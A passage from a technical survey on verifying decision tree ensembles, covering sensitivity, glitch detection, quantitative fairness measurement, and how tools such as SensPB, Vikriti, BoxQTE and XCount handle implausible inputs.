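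Ahmad and colleagues' tool, SensPB, encodes the problem as pseudo-Boolean constraints, which are linear inequalities over true/false variables and are also used to encode boosted trees for SAT solvers. The two copies of the ensemble share threshold variables for every feature that must stay the same. SensPB rounds leaf values to whole multiples of a small unit, always in the direction that makes a counterexample easier to find. An "unsat" result is therefore reliable, but a counterexample may fall slightly short of the required gap. With the experiments' settings, each total could be off by about 0.1.

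SensPB was compared with a plain SMT encoding on 13 XGBoost models, testing one feature at a time with a one-hour limit. The plain encoding timed out on eight of the models. On one of these, with 200 trees of depth 6 and ten features, SensPB took an average of 16 seconds per feature. It timed out on some features of two other models. Both versions used Z3, so the difference comes from the encoding. Veritas, which can search for the largest difference between two such inputs, ran out of time or memory on the three largest models it was tested on.

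A later method uses MILP instead. According to Naik and colleagues, it handles larger ensembles and more than two classes, and it looks for pairs of inputs that are close to the data distribution.

### Glitches

The training data may justify a change of class between similar inputs. If a university admits everyone above a certain grade, an applicant just above it and one just below it should get different results. But if a model rejects grades of 8.6 and 8.7 and accepts 8.65, something is probably wrong. *Glitches in Decision Tree Ensemble Models* (Chandra, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) calls such an oscillation a glitch.

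A glitch consists of three inputs that differ in only one feature. As this feature rises from x⁻ to x to x⁺, the output f rises and then falls, or falls and then rises. Its magnitude is the smaller of the two jumps divided by the distance between the outer inputs:

```
min( |f(x) − f(x⁻)|, |f(x) − f(x⁺)| )  /  |x⁺ − x⁻|
```

The three-tree ensemble has a glitch when x2 is fixed at 4. The total is −1 for x1 up to 3, +1 between 3 and 5, and −1 again above 5. Both jumps are 2 and the outer inputs have to be just over 2 apart, so the glitch's magnitude is just under 1.

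Chandra and colleagues argue that robustness violations are a poor guide to errors. To support this, they compared violations with the training data, counting a violation as expected if training examples with different labels lay within the same small region. Most violations were expected on six of ten models, but the other four support the argument less. On one of those four, tests around 2,200 inputs found 258 violations. Only 35 were expected, 137 had nearby training examples with just one label, and 86 had too few nearby examples to judge. There were 34 glitches around the same inputs.

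Some glitches look like real errors. In a breast cancer model, the predicted risk drops sharply and then rises as one measure of deformed cell boundaries increases within a tiny range. Three oncologists independently confirmed that this makes no medical sense. Other oscillations may reflect real patterns, so someone who knows the field has to judge each one.

Finding glitches is NP-complete even for trees of depth 4, and the formula uses three copies of the ensemble. Chandra and colleagues built a tool, Vikriti, that can use either MILP with Gurobi or SMT with Z3. They tested 15 models of up to 1,000 trees, one feature at a time, with a limit of 5,000 seconds, and found glitches in almost every model. On ten of the models, Z3 timed out on every feature, while Gurobi solved nearly all of them. On an ordinary diabetes model, Gurobi took 0.8 seconds per feature on average and Z3 took 1,149 seconds.

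### Measuring how much of the input space is affected

Since nearly every model violates some global property, a single counterexample reveals little about how serious the problem is. In *Quantitative Verification of Fairness in Tree Ensembles*, Zhao, Toda and Kitamura (2025) measure the share of the input space in which violations occur, considering only inputs where the model's confidence exceeds a chosen threshold. An input violates fairness if its class can change when its sensitive features change and its other features change slightly or not at all.

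Their tool, BoxQTE, uses SMT throughout:

1. Z3 finds a combination of leaves, one per tree, for which the confidence is high enough. All inputs in its box get the same prediction.
2. Z3 lists the boxes with the other class that an allowed change can reach from there.
3. For each of these, the program computes the part of the first box from which the change is possible. This part is also a box.
4. The program adds the volume of all these parts together, counting overlaps once, and moves on to the next combination.

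If it stops early, the boxes it has finished still provide a lower and an upper bound on the share.

Zhao and colleagues tested this on XGBoost models with 50 trees of depth 3, trained on five datasets. Without a confidence threshold, all 25 checks finished within ten minutes and took 131 seconds on average. For a model of bank customers, changing age alone could change the class in about 8% of the input space. For a credit model, the share was 0.04%. Such small regions are hard to find by testing. In an hour, the best of four testing tools found 1,930 violating inputs for the credit model, while BoxQTE computed the regions and drew almost a million violating inputs from them in 32 seconds. However, the models were small, and the number of boxes usually grows exponentially with the size of the ensemble.

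Naik and colleagues count the sensitive cells of the threshold grid instead of measuring their volume. A cell is sensitive if moving the chosen features past a limited number of thresholds can change the output by more than a given amount.

The percentage of cells with a given property can differ from the percentage of the input space they cover. In the three-tree example, changing x1 alone can flip the class from six of the nine cells, or 67%. If both features range from 0 to 10, these cells cover 60% of the square. The difference can be much larger in real models, because many thresholds may fall within a narrow range and create many tiny cells.

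The XCount tool uses decision diagrams instead of SMT to represent the trees. These are compact graphs that store repeated parts of a function only once. XCount splits the count into smaller problems, one for each pair of settings of the sensitive features, and combines the results by random sampling so that overlapping cells count only once. This gives an estimate, which in the experiments had at least a 90% chance of being within 10% of the true count.

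The tests covered 3,194 problems from ten datasets, using ensembles of 10 to 100 trees with depths from 3 to 6. With a limit of half an hour per problem, XCount solved 1,552, just under half, and Ganak, a general program for counting the solutions of a CNF formula, solved 721.

### Violations at implausible inputs

A search over all inputs includes many that will never occur, such as a married five-year-old, and so do volumes and counts. If age can change the class in 8% of the input space, the share of the bank's customers for whom it matters could be far lower or far higher, depending on where they lie in that space.

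Results at single inputs can differ greatly from checks over the whole input space, as Gisolfi's census forests show. After listing the boxes that contain fairness violations, he found that between 1 and 303 of the 40,700 people in the test data (less than 1%) fell inside them, depending on the forest.

The global checks differ in how they deal with this problem:

| Check | Method | Treatment of implausible inputs |
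|---|---|---|
| Global robustness, Gisolfi | SAT | optional limit to boxes around the training examples |
| Sensitivity, Ahmad and colleagues | pseudo-Boolean constraints in Z3 | none, but the later MILP method prefers pairs near the data |
| Glitches, Chandra and colleagues | MILP, or SMT at much lower speed | optional limit to a chosen part of the input space |
| Share of violations, Zhao and colleagues | SMT | limits each feature to its range |
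| Number of sensitive cells, Naik and colleagues | decision diagrams | none |

A confidence threshold doesn't solve the problem, because a model can be very confident about an input unlike anything in its training data.

Limiting the search to inputs near training examples is more direct. When Gisolfi tried this in a small fairness experiment, the remaining counterexamples affected different groups more evenly. One kind of unfairness had apparently occurred mostly far from any data. But a limited search also misses violations at rare but possible inputs. For instance, Kumar's models of earthquake damage violated the distance rule in an area with only four training sites, where an ordinary accuracy test is unlikely to find a mistake.

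Explicit rules avoid this drawback. A rule that married people must have reached the legal marriage age removes only inputs that cannot occur. It is also easy to add to a formula, but someone has to think of every such rule and write it down.
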